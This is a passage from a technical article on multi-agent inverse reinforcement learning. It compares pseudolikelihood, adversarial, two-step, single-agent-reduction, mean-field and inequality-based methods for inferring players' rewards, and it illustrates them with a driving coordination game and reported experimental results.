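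The slope of the log-pseudolikelihood again compares what the observer recorded with what the model expects. For one player and one meeting it is

∇rᵢ(a) − Σ_b P(b | a₋ᵢ; θ) ∇rᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)

In a very long record, the average slope is zero if the model's response probabilities equal the frequencies with which players took each action given the others' actions. Yu and colleagues use this in their second theorem to claim that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the slope has a zero that approaches the maximum of the joint likelihood.

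The pseudolikelihood can do better than the joint likelihood it replaces. In the ten meetings on the less rewarding right-hand side, each driver's choice of Right has probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ) given that the other chose Right. This probability rises with θ, so the pseudolikelihood correctly favours a positive θ where the joint likelihood favours zero. The pseudolikelihood conditions on the other driver's side, so it doesn't require a prediction of which convention the drivers follow.

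But the method assumes that the players responded to each other's actions. Suppose the drivers instead choose independently, in the left-hand logit equilibrium at θ = 3. They match at 87% of meetings, and the pseudolikelihood estimate approaches 1.89 instead of 3. If the observer allows any reward, not just one for matching, the estimated reward favours keeping left and gives no value to matching, because each driver keeps left 93% of the time whatever the other does.

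### When the responses do not fit together

Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' policies "form a unique LSBRE". Fu and colleagues take this to mean that the method works only in games with a unique equilibrium. That is a misleading description of the restriction. With finitely many actions and a fixed procedure for choosing who revises next, positive probabilities already guarantee one stationary distribution for every reward, including rewards under which the game has many Nash or logit equilibria. (Continuous actions need an extra condition, such as bounded rewards on a bounded set of actions.)

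However, different procedures can lead to different distributions unless the response formulas are compatible, meaning that one joint distribution has all of them as its conditional probabilities. If they are compatible, the process is Gibbs sampling, a standard sampling method, and any order of revision gives that joint distribution. The formulas are compatible in one-shot potential games and in any one-shot game where the players share a reward.

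Matching pennies is not. At θ = 3 driver 1 creates a match with probability 0.953 when it revises, and driver 2 creates a mismatch with the same probability. The long-run frequency of matches then depends entirely on who revises when:

| Procedure | Matches |
|---|---|
| Fixed order, recorded after driver 1 revises | 95% |
| Fixed order, recorded after driver 2 revises | 5% |
| A random driver revises, each equally often | 50% |
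| A random driver revises, driver 1 twice as often | 65% |

Statisticians know this problem from dependency networks, which specify each variable's probabilities given the others without ensuring that these conditionals are consistent. *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2013) warns that the joint distribution of an inconsistent network depends on the order in which the sampler visits the variables. *GSNs* (2015) proposes choosing the next variable at random, which can define a joint distribution even when the conditionals are inconsistent. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) adds that sampling in a fixed order generally has no stationary distribution if each single-variable update counts as a step, because the update rule changes from step to step. In Yu and colleagues' definition for one-shot games, the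 players revise in a fixed order, while their definition for Markov games appears to pick the next player at random. The two definitions therefore describe different behaviour when the players' conditional responses are inconsistent.

Incompatibility also undermines the second theorem. Its proof needs the conditional probabilities of the stationary distribution to equal the response formulas, and *Closed-Form Learning of Markov Networks from Dependency Networks* (2012) notes that in an inconsistent network they may not. In matching pennies, a match contributes σ from driver 1 and 1 − σ from driver 2, while a mismatch contributes 1 − σ from driver 1 and σ from driver 2. The pseudolikelihood of any record is therefore a power of σ(1 − σ), which peaks at θ = 0. Suppose the demonstrators have θ = 3 and driver 1 always revises last, producing a long record with 95% matches. Maximizing the joint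 likelihood for that order would recover θ = 3, but maximizing the pseudolikelihood would still give θ = 0.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the responses may be incompatible, but say that conditionals learned from a large dataset are nearly consistent with one another and the sampler works well. This applies to conditionals estimated from observations of a single joint distribution. Here the conditionals come from the players' rewards, and if those rewards conflict, more data will not make the conditionals consistent.

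Sharing a reward may not be enough in a game with several steps either, because each player's action value includes only its own future entropy. Suppose matching leads to a state where driver 1 has two equally good options and driver 2 has only one worth taking, and mismatching leads to the reverse. Even with identical rewards, driver 1's action value is nearly log 2 higher for matching, and driver 2's is higher by the same amount for mismatching. The first step then resembles matching pennies with θ of about 0.69.

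### One discriminator for each player

With many states and unknown transition probabilities, an observer cannot compute even the pseudolikelihood directly, because the responses depend on action values. Yu and colleagues' first theorem offers a way round. It states that each player's responses in an LSBRE solve an entropy-regularised one-player problem, given the others' behaviour. (The proof again treats the response formulas as the conditionals of the joint policy.) The observer can then approximate the slope of the pseudolikelihood by the slope of

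expected total reward of player i in the demonstrations − log Zᵢ

summed over the players, where Zᵢ is the partition function of player i's own problem.

Multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL) estimates Zᵢ by using single-agent adversarial IRL once per player. Each player has its own policy qᵢ(aᵢ | s) and discriminator. The discriminator has the single-agent form, except that fᵢ(s, a) depends on the joint action, while qᵢ gives the probability of player i's action alone. In each round, the current policies generate trajectories together, each discriminator is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from those trajectories, and a reinforcement learning step updates each policy to raise the average of fᵢ − log qᵢ.

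In a one-shot game, perfect discriminators would learn fᵢ(a) = log μ(a) − log q₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where μ is the distribution of the recorded joint actions. If we compare two actions of player i while holding the others' actions fixed, the second term cancels, leaving the log-odds of player i's recorded response. For LSBRE demonstrations in the driving game at θ = 3, fᵢ is higher for a match than for a mismatch by ln(0.476/0.024) ≈ 3, which is the correct value, θ. These differences in fᵢ don't depend on the generated policies, provided that those policies sometimes take every action.

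Each policy, however, depends only on the state, so the drivers choose independently and cannot reproduce the correlated behaviour of an LSBRE. Maximising the average of fᵢ − log qᵢ also makes each policy a logit response to the other policies. At θ = 3 the game has three logit equilibria, so the algorithm may learn the correct reward from a record split evenly between the two sides and still return a pair of drivers who keep left 93% of the time.

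### The first experiments

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks in which simple agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In competitive keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary that isn't told which landmark is the target tries to block it. Yu and colleagues trained the demonstrators by reinforcement learning on the true rewards and recorded 200 runs of 50 steps each. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, the multi-agent imitation method of Song and colleagues.

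The table gives the average linear correlation between learned and true rewards, as Yu and colleagues report it.

| Task | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Competitive keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 |

MA-AIRL also imitated better than MA-GAIL. In navigation, its agents scored −47.5 and MA-GAIL's scored −52.8, while the demonstrators scored −43.2 and random play scored −391. In keep-away, an expert opponent scored lower against MA-AIRL's adversary (−7.37) than against MA-GAIL's (−6.92).

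These results are encouraging, especially since nobody had trained the demonstrators to follow an LSBRE. But MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for reward learning because its discriminators approach one half everywhere as imitation succeeds, and its correlation with the true reward fell during training. Correlation also ignores the scale of the reward. MA-AIRL's lowest correlation comes from the competitive task, where the theory gives the least support, but one competitive task is not enough to establish that incompatibility was the cause.

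### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly used MA-AIRL as a baseline, with mixed results. Haynam and colleagues compared it with their own method, MAMQL, which averages each player's action values over the other players' policies.

| Average return | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (collecting gems on a grid) | 14.42 | 2.04 | 13.05 |
| Overcooked (cooking together) | 24.3 | 0.01 | 13.23 |
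| Highway-Env (four cars at a crossing) | 1.72 | −1.62 | 1.71 |

In Gems and at the crossing, MA-AIRL did worse even than copying each player's recorded actions by supervised learning.

Zhang and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared MA-AIRL with their own method, MA-UITD. In a cooperative task with two agents and two landmarks, MA-AIRL scored −22.1, close to the demonstrators' −21.6, while MAMQL scored −28.1. MA-AIRL's learned rewards were less accurate than MA-UITD's, with a correlation of 0.64 in that task against 0.94. In a competitive pushing task, MA-AIRL's correlations were 0.58 for the agent seeking the target and 0.18 for the adversary. Both groups were testing a competitor's method against their own. Zhang and colleagues report that they searched extensively for good settings for all three methods, but they trained each only three times.

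Their version of Gems comes closest to the problem of several equilibria. Two players can each collect a private gem worth 1, or meet to collect a purple gem worth 6. Half of the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive. Purple gems made up 51% of the gems collected by MAMQL's policies and 45% for MA-UITD's, but MA-AIRL's policies collected none. Independent policies that had settled into one of several logit equilibria would behave like this, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. The correlation between MA-AIRL's learned rewards and the true ones was only 0.23, so its reward estimate also failed in this game.

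## Can each player's reward be learned separately, given how the others behaved?

Multi-agent adversarial IRL trains all the players' policies together, so it may return a different equilibrium from the one the demonstrators followed. An observer can avoid predicting an equilibrium by learning each player's reward separately. For each player, the observer estimates the other players' policies from their recorded actions, holds those estimates fixed, and solves the single-agent problem that remains. If the return includes entropy, that problem has exactly one best policy for each candidate reward, and therefore one likelihood. The game may have other equilibria under the same reward, but the recorded actions show which one the players followed.

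### One driver at a time

Suppose a long record shows each driver going Left at 92.9% of meetings. To learn from driver 1's choices, the observer sets driver 2's probability of Left to q̂ = 0.929. At λ = 1, a driver 1 with reward θ then goes Left with probability

p(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(2q̂ − 1))) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.858θ))

This is the formula for a logit equilibrium, except that q̂ is now a number from the record instead of an unknown that changes with θ. The likelihood of driver 1's choices is highest where p(θ) equals the observed 0.929:

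θ = ln(0.929/0.071)/0.858 ≈ 3.0

Driver 2's choices give the same answer. At θ = 3 the game has three logit equilibria, but the observer doesn't need to find the other two. With 1,000 meetings, the standard error is about 0.06, including the error in q̂.

For most candidate values of θ, q̂ is not part of any equilibrium. At θ = −1, for example, no pair of drivers would both keep left 92.9% of the time. This is not a problem, because the observer only checks how well driver 1's choices fit a response to the drivers it actually met.

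The method works equally well for the other convention. If drivers go Left at only 7.1% of meetings, both the log-odds and the factor 2q̂ − 1 change sign, and the estimate is again 3. Ten meetings on the right favour a positive θ even if the reward for matching on the left would be three times as large, whereas the joint likelihood under LSBRE peaked at θ = 0 for that record.

Here the observer fixes the other driver's policy, rather than their action at each meeting as the pseudolikelihood does. This avoids the pseudolikelihood's underestimate of θ if the drivers choose independently. But if they watch each other and choose the same side 95% of the time, split evenly between the two sides, then q̂ is ½ and the observer learns nothing about θ from this method.

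### Pooling two conventions

The same failure occurs when a record mixes two equilibria. Suppose half of the meetings come from a country that keeps left and half from one that keeps right, with θ = 3 in both. Each driver goes Left in 50% of the pooled meetings, so q̂ = ½ and the advantage of Left, θ(2q̂ − 1), is zero for every θ. The likelihood is therefore flat in θ, and more data from the same two countries would not help to estimate it.

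Unequal shares give a definite estimate, but it is wrong.

| Share of meetings from the left-hand country | Left in the pooled record | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 84.3% | 2.45 |
| 60% | 58.6% | 2.02 |
| 50% | 50% | none |

An observer who knows which country each meeting comes from can estimate q̂ separately for each country and add the two log-likelihoods, which again gives θ = 3. The game can therefore have any number of equilibria, as long as each set of demonstrations used to estimate play comes from only one of them.

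If the countries are not labelled, the observer may still be able to tell that the record mixes more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who independently go Left half the time would match at half of their meetings, but the pooled drivers match at 87%. De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, developed a test for multiple equilibria that uses correlations like this one. They also showed that the sign of the correlation can reveal whether players gain by acting alike, so here the observer could recover the sign of θ. The test assumes that the players' private information is independent. If both drivers could see a traffic light that the observer missed, their choices would be correlated even in a single equilibrium.

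### Two-step estimators

Economists call this approach two-step estimation, and they developed it first for a single agent. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, wanted to avoid solving the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward. In the model where each action's payoff includes a private random shock, which produces softmax choices, action probabilities reveal differences in value:

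ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The researcher estimates the left-hand side from how often people chose each action. The same frequencies show how people will act later, so the researcher can calculate the expected future payoffs on the right-hand side without solving for the best policy. Hotz and Miller applied the method to couples' decisions about contraception.

In a game, the first step estimates every player's choice probabilities in each state, and the second finds the reward parameters under which each player's choices are the best noisy response to the others. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, proposed estimators of this kind to deal with both multiple equilibria and the heavy computation needed to find them. They also warned that two-step estimates can be badly biased in small samples because errors in the first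 step carry over into the second.

Their remedy is to repeat the steps. After estimating the reward, the researcher computes how each player would respond under it, replaces the first-step probabilities with those responses, and estimates the reward again. Suppose driver 1 has been observed many times, going Left 92.9% of the time, but driver 2 has been observed only five times, going Left in four of them. Setting q̂ = 0.8 gives θ = 4.29. With that θ, driver 2 would go Left 97.5% of the time, and using this figure for q̂ gives θ = 2.71. The next three rounds give 3.13, 2.95 and 3.02, approaching 3.

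Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) showed that the method, even when repeated, can converge to the wrong estimate if the equilibrium in the data is unstable, meaning that players' repeated responses to each other lead away from it.

Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, replace the likelihood in the second step with inequalities. They simulate each firm's future payoffs under the estimated policies, then again with only that firm following a different policy. In equilibrium no firm should gain from the change, so they look for the parameters that violate these inequalities least. If payoffs are linear in the parameters, the researcher can run the simulations once and reuse the feature totals for every candidate set of parameters.

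All of these methods assume that the estimated probabilities match what the players expected. That is reasonable if each player's shocks are private and independent of the others', but it fails if, for example, two airlines both know that a route is unusually profitable and the researcher does not. The researcher then cannot tell busy routes from quiet ones in the data, and the estimated entry rate is an average that neither airline used, which is the same error as pooling drivers from two countries.

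### Reducing a game to single-agent problems

Fu and colleagues bring the idea to IRL with a method they call the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction, or IESAR. In a Markov game, they first estimate each player's policy by supervised learning. For player i, averaging over the others' estimated actions gives an ordinary decision process with transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ

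Any suitable single-agent IRL method then learns a reward for player i.

"Suitable" here means utility matching. An agent that optimises the learned reward must get a return within ε of the demonstrator's under *every* reward in the class being considered. This rules out the zero reward in most cases, because an agent optimising it may do anything.

Their first theorem states that the recorded behaviour is then an ε-equilibrium under the learned rewards. This follows because utility matching applies to every reward, including the learned one, so the demonstrator does at most ε worse on the learned reward than the agent optimising it. This guarantee is weak by itself, since the recorded behaviour is also an equilibrium under the zero reward.

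The second theorem covers the case where every player optimises its learned reward at once. In a one-shot game with N players, the resulting behaviour is strongly rational up to an error of 2Nε. If the demonstrators were in a δ-equilibrium under their true rewards, the new players are in a (2Nε + δ)-equilibrium under those same rewards. The proof replaces the demonstrators with the learned policies one at a time, and each replacement changes a player's reward by at most ε. The argument needs a reward class broad enough to cover every way the opponents might play, and it fails in most Markov games because replacing one player changes which states the others reach.

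Utility matching is harder when the demonstrators randomise. Suppose driver 1 chooses between Left and Right by tossing a fair coin, and the reward class includes a preference for either side. Under any learned reward, always going Left or always going Right is optimal, so an ordinary optimiser returns one of these policies. Neither matches the driver's expected payoff under a reward for going Left. A soft-optimal policy can match it, but it does not fully maximise the learned reward, so the proof of the first theorem needs an extra term. In a one-shot game this term is at most (log n)/λ, the same bound as for regret in a logit equilibrium.

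Fu and colleagues first tested the reduction in a two-player version of keep-away, with ten runs of each method. Lower regret is better, and the largest regret in the table is for the players' true rewards.

| | Demonstrators | Supervised copying | MA-GAIL | IESAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest regret** | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| **Player 1's return** | −3.84 | −3.87 | −3.94 | −6.50 |
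| **Player 2's return** | 0.045 | −0.030 | 0.155 | −0.122 |

Random play had a regret of 41.3, so Fu and colleagues reasonably treat the three methods as roughly equal on regret. That is a good result for IESAR, because the players in this game influence each other's states, so the second theorem does not apply. But player 1 did clearly worse under IESAR than in the demonstrations. This is compatible with low regret, since two equilibria can have different returns, and the researchers could only estimate regret by using gradient descent to search for better policies. Supervised copying did just as well without learning any reward, so the test provides little evidence about whether the learned rewards are right.

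A second test, on a game of chicken, shows more directly what the reduction learns. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. In the demonstrations, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. With the size of the rewards fixed to rule out the all-zero solution, IESAR gave driver 1 a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and gave driver 2 −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight. Players with these rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly.

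The true game has three equilibria, but the learned game has only one, because each driver in it prefers its recorded action whatever the other does. When the other players' behavior is fixed, the data can't show how a player's reward depends on it, so a reward that depends only on the player's own actions fits perfectly. The driving example recovered θ = 3 only because the observer assumed that drivers care about matching. Without that assumption, the same record is also consistent with drivers who get a reward of 2.57 for driving on the left, whether or not they match.

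The third test made such an assumption. Four simulated bidders, with average valuations between 1 and 2, took part in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the kind of auction search engines use to sell advertising slots. The observer knew how valuations and prices determine payoffs and had to estimate only each bidder's average valuation. The estimates were close to the true values in all three auctions. In the first-price auction, a bidder using the learned valuation earned 0.252 on average, compared with 0.257 for one who knew the true valuation and 0.223 for one using an unrestricted neural network as its learned reward. The gap grew when the rivals' valuations changed.

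### Fixed actions or fixed rules?

In a game with several moves, "holding the others fixed" can mean fixing either their recorded actions or their rules for reacting. Suppose two cars approach a merging lane, and the second slows down whenever the first speeds up. If an observer fixes the second car's recorded speeds instead of its rule, speeding up looks more dangerous than it was, because the observer assumes that the second car would not have slowed down. If the first driver sped up anyway, they would then seem more willing to risk a collision than they were.

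Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) separate the two cases in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which extends Ziebart and colleagues' method to several players with continuous states and controls. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player commits to a whole sequence of controls, so if one player deviates, the others' controls stay the same. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player commits to a rule that depends on the current state, so if one player deviates, the others may act differently. The paper also covers cooperative players whose joint behaviour is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For each case, it gives an estimation method and results on when the estimates are unbiased, and it demonstrates the methods in simulation.

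IESAR and the two-step estimators hold the other players' decision rules fixed. This suits players who react to each other, but the observer has to know how the others would behave in states a player might reach by deviating.

### States the record rarely shows

Suppose driver 1 can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or go out and play the driving game, and that it acts optimally and always stays at home. If driver 2 would have kept left, going out would have been worth θ, so θ is at most 0.6. If driver 2 would have tossed a coin, going out would have been worth θ/2, so θ could be as high as 1.2. The drivers never meet, so the observer can't tell which limit applies, however many days the record covers.

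Noisy players eventually visit every state that their actions can reach, but this may take a very long time. At λ = 1, a player choosing between two actions takes the one worth 10 less about once in 22,000 decisions. Even after ten visits to a state, the estimated frequency of an action there has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that such errors can do. If the estimated policies are within c of the true ones in every state, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), then the estimation errors add at most

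2 r_max N c / (1 − γ)²

to the mismatch in returns, where r_max is the largest reward. With two players, r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1% in every state, this is 4, and the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 400 and the largest possible return is 100, so it guarantees nothing. The condition is also demanding, because c is the *worst* error over all states, including those that the demonstrators almost never visited.

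*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that some dependence on unvisited states is unavoidable when a learner tries to reproduce a Nash equilibrium in a Markov game from recorded play alone. How well the learner can do depends on a coefficient that compares how often a deviating player would visit each state with how often the demonstrators visited it. If a profitable deviation could lead to a state missing from the record, the coefficient is infinite, and no method can guarantee a small Nash gap even from unlimited data. If the coefficient is finite, copying the recorded actions achieves a small Nash gap given enough data.

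Their bound applies to copying an equilibrium, not to learning rewards, but an observer who conditions on recorded play faces the same gap in the data, as the example of the driver who stays at home shows. Freihaut and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner ask the demonstrators what they would do in states it chooses, which an observer with only old recordings can't do. To reach a Nash gap of ε, one of their algorithms needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries if it has a procedure for computing best responses, and another needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ without one.

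### Very large populations

This difficulty is much smaller in a mean-field game, because one player in a very large population cannot change the mean field by deviating. The observer needs to know the population distribution that occurred, but not how the population would have reacted if the player had acted differently.

Suppose 92.9% of drivers keep left in the population version of the driving game. A driver's soft-optimal response to that share follows the same formula as in the two-driver game, so the estimate is again θ = 3. The observer has measured the share, which is the mean field, and so does not need to predict it.

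Chen and colleagues use this shortcut in their mean-field version of adversarial IRL. In principle, every candidate reward has its own equilibrium and mean field, and the likelihood of a trajectory depends on both. No formula gives the mean field as a function of the reward, so they replace it with the observed one, which is the fraction of recorded agents in each state at each time. An agent's rewards and transitions then no longer depend on an unknown mean field, so single-agent adversarial IRL applies, with a separate policy for each time step.

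They prove that, as the number of trajectories grows, the simplified likelihood has a stationary point that maximises the original likelihood. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from a unique entropy-regularised equilibrium, because the original likelihood would not be well defined otherwise. Computing the simplified likelihood requires only a unique best response to the observed mean field, which any positive amount of entropy regularisation guarantees.

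Chen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including investment in product quality, the spread of malware and rock-paper-scissors. They compared it with two earlier methods, one that learns the population's average reward and one that looks for a reward that separates the recorded equilibrium from the alternatives by a wide margin. When the demonstrators' entropy weight was 1, the adversarial method produced the policies closest to theirs on every task.

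The two methods performed more similarly when entropy was weaker. With no entropy in the demonstrators' behaviour, the margin method did slightly better on all five tasks. In a virus-infection task, for instance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' policies was 1.34 for the margin method and 1.50 for the adversarial method. At an entropy weight of 0.1, the adversarial method did better on all five tasks, with a divergence of 1.54 in the virus task against 1.80 for the margin method. These scores are computed from policies that respond to the *demonstrators'* mean field, so a learned reward can score well even if it also allows equilibria that the demonstrators didn't follow.

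Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, start from an ordinary mean-field equilibrium instead of an entropy-regularised one. They consider a population whose distribution over states, μ_E, stays constant, and assume that the observer knows μ_E, the transition probabilities and the demonstrators' discounted feature totals. They then choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that keep the population at μ_E and match those totals.

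Any such policy forms an equilibrium with μ_E under the demonstrators' true reward. It matches the feature totals, so it earns the same return as the demonstrators' policy and is also a best response to μ_E. It also leaves μ_E unchanged. The observer can therefore recover an exact equilibrium without knowing the reward. This requires fixing μ_E at its observed value. Anahtarci and colleagues point out that if the observer also chose the mean field to maximise entropy, the result might not be an equilibrium.

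The problem is not convex in the policy, but it becomes convex in the visit frequencies

ν(s, a) = μ_E(s) π(a | s)

The single-agent uniqueness argument then applies, so there is one solution. That solution determines the policy in every state the population visits and leaves it arbitrary elsewhere.

To show that the reward weights are also unique, Anahtarci and colleagues assume that certain vectors span the whole space of multipliers. Each vector combines the features of a state and action, the probabilities of the next state, and an indicator of the current state. This assumption can never hold, because the next-state probabilities and the indicator each sum to 1, so the vectors always miss one direction. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), Alkır, Saldı and colleagues remove the redundant directions, which do not affect the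 policy, and prove uniqueness for the rest under a weaker spanning condition.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, drop the fixed list of features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two situations are, and the reward becomes a weighted sum of similarities to reference situations, which allows it to be non-linear. They state explicitly that the equilibrium need not be unique, only that the demonstrations come from some equilibrium. Their objective is the expected discounted log-probability of the demonstrators' actions,

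Σ log π_θ(a | s) × (discounted number of times the demonstrators took a in s)

and they prove that any flat point of this function solves the maximum-entropy problem. The reward that it uses has an extra term for each state, which keeps the population at μ_E. An observer should not read that term as something the agents want.

The kernel paper also argues that this likelihood form is unavailable when the game has a finite number of steps and the mean field changes over time. It says that a flat point would then match only the feature totals over all steps, when the problem requires a match at each step. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper gives each step its own parameters. The slope with respect to the parameters for step t works out as

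γᵗ × (observed features at step t − expected features at step t)

so if every slope is zero, the features match at every step. The objection would hold only if all the steps shared one set of parameters.

Alkır and colleagues extend both versions to agents who care about their long-run average reward and do not discount the future. Without discounting, repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations is no longer guaranteed to bring different starting values together. They restore this guarantee with an assumption about transitions. For example, if every action in every state leads to one particular state with probability at least 0.1, they can subtract that common part from all the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.9 and have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. They also assume that every policy, facing any fixed mean field, leads to a single long-run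 distribution over states. This does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, because the mean field itself may still settle on different distributions.

The table summarises the four methods.

| | Assumed about the demonstrations | Known or measured | Unique | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen and colleagues** | Unique entropy-regularised equilibrium | Mean field at each time | Best response to that mean field | Five simulated tasks |
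| **Anahtarci and colleagues, linear** | Some ordinary equilibrium | Mean field, feature totals, transitions | Most random matching policy | Examples with computed equilibria |
| **Anahtarci and colleagues, kernel** | Some ordinary equilibrium | The same | Soft-optimal policy for each reward | Simulated traffic routing |
| **Alkır and colleagues** | Some ordinary equilibrium | Mean field, long-run feature averages, transitions | Most random matching policy | Simulated malware and consumer choice |

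In the traffic example, drivers' preferences between routes reversed depending on their location. The kernel method recovered the policy with less than a tenth of the error of a linear reward with a similar number of parameters. In the average-reward tests, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'. All the demonstrations were simulated, so the tests don't show how well the methods would work on real populations.

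The last three methods treat the mean field as known exactly, although in practice an observer would have to estimate it. With 100 independent trajectories, the estimated share of agents in a state that holds 5% of the population has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. More data would reduce that error but would not correct a record that combines two cities with different conventions. If drivers keep left in one city and right in the other, and each city supplies half the trajectories, the estimated mean field has half the drivers on each side, and their predicted responses to it no longer depend on θ.

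## Which rewards are consistent with one observed equilibrium?

Learning each player's reward separately avoids predicting an equilibrium, but it still requires a likelihood for each player's choices. Another approach uses no likelihoods and instead looks for the rewards that would make the observed joint policy an equilibrium. It needs no rule for selecting among equilibria, because the players have already settled on one. However, a large set of rewards usually meets this condition, and rewards that explain the observed policy equally well can lead to different predictions when the game changes.

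### Inequalities instead of probabilities

In a two-player one-shot game, suppose the observer knows both policies, π₁ and π₂. They form a Nash equilibrium if player 1's rewards R₁ satisfy

Σ_b π₂(b) R₁(a′, b) ≤ Σₐ Σ_b π₁(a) π₂(b) R₁(a, b) for every action a′

and player 2's rewards satisfy the matching inequalities. The left-hand side is what player 1 would get by switching to a′, and the right-hand side is what it gets now. Only the rewards are unknown, so the inequalities are linear, and the rewards that satisfy them form a convex set. The zero reward is always in this set, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≤ 0.

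For (Left, Left) in the driving game, the inequalities reduce to θ ≥ 0. If the observer doesn't assume that drivers care about matching, each driver has four unknown rewards, and the only constraint for driver 1 is

R₁(Left, Left) ≥ R₁(Right, Left)

The rewards for meeting a driver on the right could be anything.

In a Markov game, action values take the place of immediate rewards. With the joint policy and the transition probabilities fixed, each player's value function Vᵢ and action values Qᵢ are linear in its rewards. The joint policy is an equilibrium from every state if

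Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every player i, state s and action aᵢ

where the sum runs over the other players' actions. With two players, N states and M actions each, this gives 2NM inequalities for 2NM² unknown rewards.

### Five kinds of equilibrium

An observer who knows what kind of equilibrium the players follow can add more inequalities. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, study five possibilities for two players:

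- a cooperative strategy, which maximises the players' total return
- an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no player would lose if the other changed its policy
- a coordination equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that gives every player its highest possible return
- the correlated equilibrium with the largest total return
- the Nash equilibrium with the largest total return

For the first three, they give linear conditions that they describe as necessary and sufficient for the observed policy to be the unique equilibrium of its kind. They know of no such conditions for the last two. To check that an equilibrium has the largest total return, the observer must compare it with all the other equilibria, which depend on the unknown rewards. A cooperative strategy is easier to check because the observer only has to compare it with a fixed list of joint actions.

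However, the conditions do not guarantee a unique policy. In the driving game with θ = 1, both players choosing Left is a cooperative strategy and a coordination equilibrium, and so is both choosing Right. All coordination equilibria of a game give the players the same returns, but a likelihood requires unique action probabilities. Lin and colleagues nevertheless use the same all-or-nothing likelihood and Gaussian prior as in the zero-sum method, so the prior again has to rule out the zero reward.

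For the two equilibria with the largest total return, Lin and colleagues look for rewards that bring the observed total close to the best total that full cooperation could achieve. Setting every reward to zero makes this gap zero, so they also maximise the observed total and suggest a penalty on non-zero rewards. If the observer of (Left, Left) caps each reward at 1 and uses a mild penalty, the method gives both drivers 1 for meeting on the left and 0 for everything else. These rewards imply that drivers gain nothing from meeting on the right, although no one observed them there.

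Lin and colleagues tested four of the methods on two grid games in which two players try to get home. They compared these methods with single-agent Bayesian IRL, which treats the other player as part of the environment, and with an earlier multi-agent method that assumes only a Nash equilibrium. The table gives the errors in the rewards learned for the first game, with each learned reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

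| Players' behaviour | Matching method | Single-agent IRL | Earlier multi-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative strategy** | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| **Coordination equilibrium** | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| **Best correlated equilibrium** | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| **Best Nash equilibrium** | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

The second game gave similar results. These errors are very small, but the observer knew the full policies, the transition probabilities and the kind of equilibrium. A sparsity penalty also favours rewards like the true one, which was 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise.

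Lin and colleagues tested the adversarial method on a ball game much like the one in the zero-sum study. The results again depended heavily on the prior. With the vaguest prior, a player using the learned rewards never beat a player who knew the true rewards, and lost between 32% and 58% of games depending on the rules. With the most informative prior, the two players were about even.

### Minimising the temptation to deviate

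Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the inequalities into a contest over regret. One side chooses the reward parameters θ to minimise the players' total regret for the observed behaviour, and the other chooses deviations to maximise it:

min over θ of max over π′ of Σᵢ [Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; θ) − Jᵢ(π; θ)]

Here π is the observed joint policy. If some θ makes π an equilibrium, the minimum is zero, and the minimizers are exactly the parameters that satisfy the inequalities.

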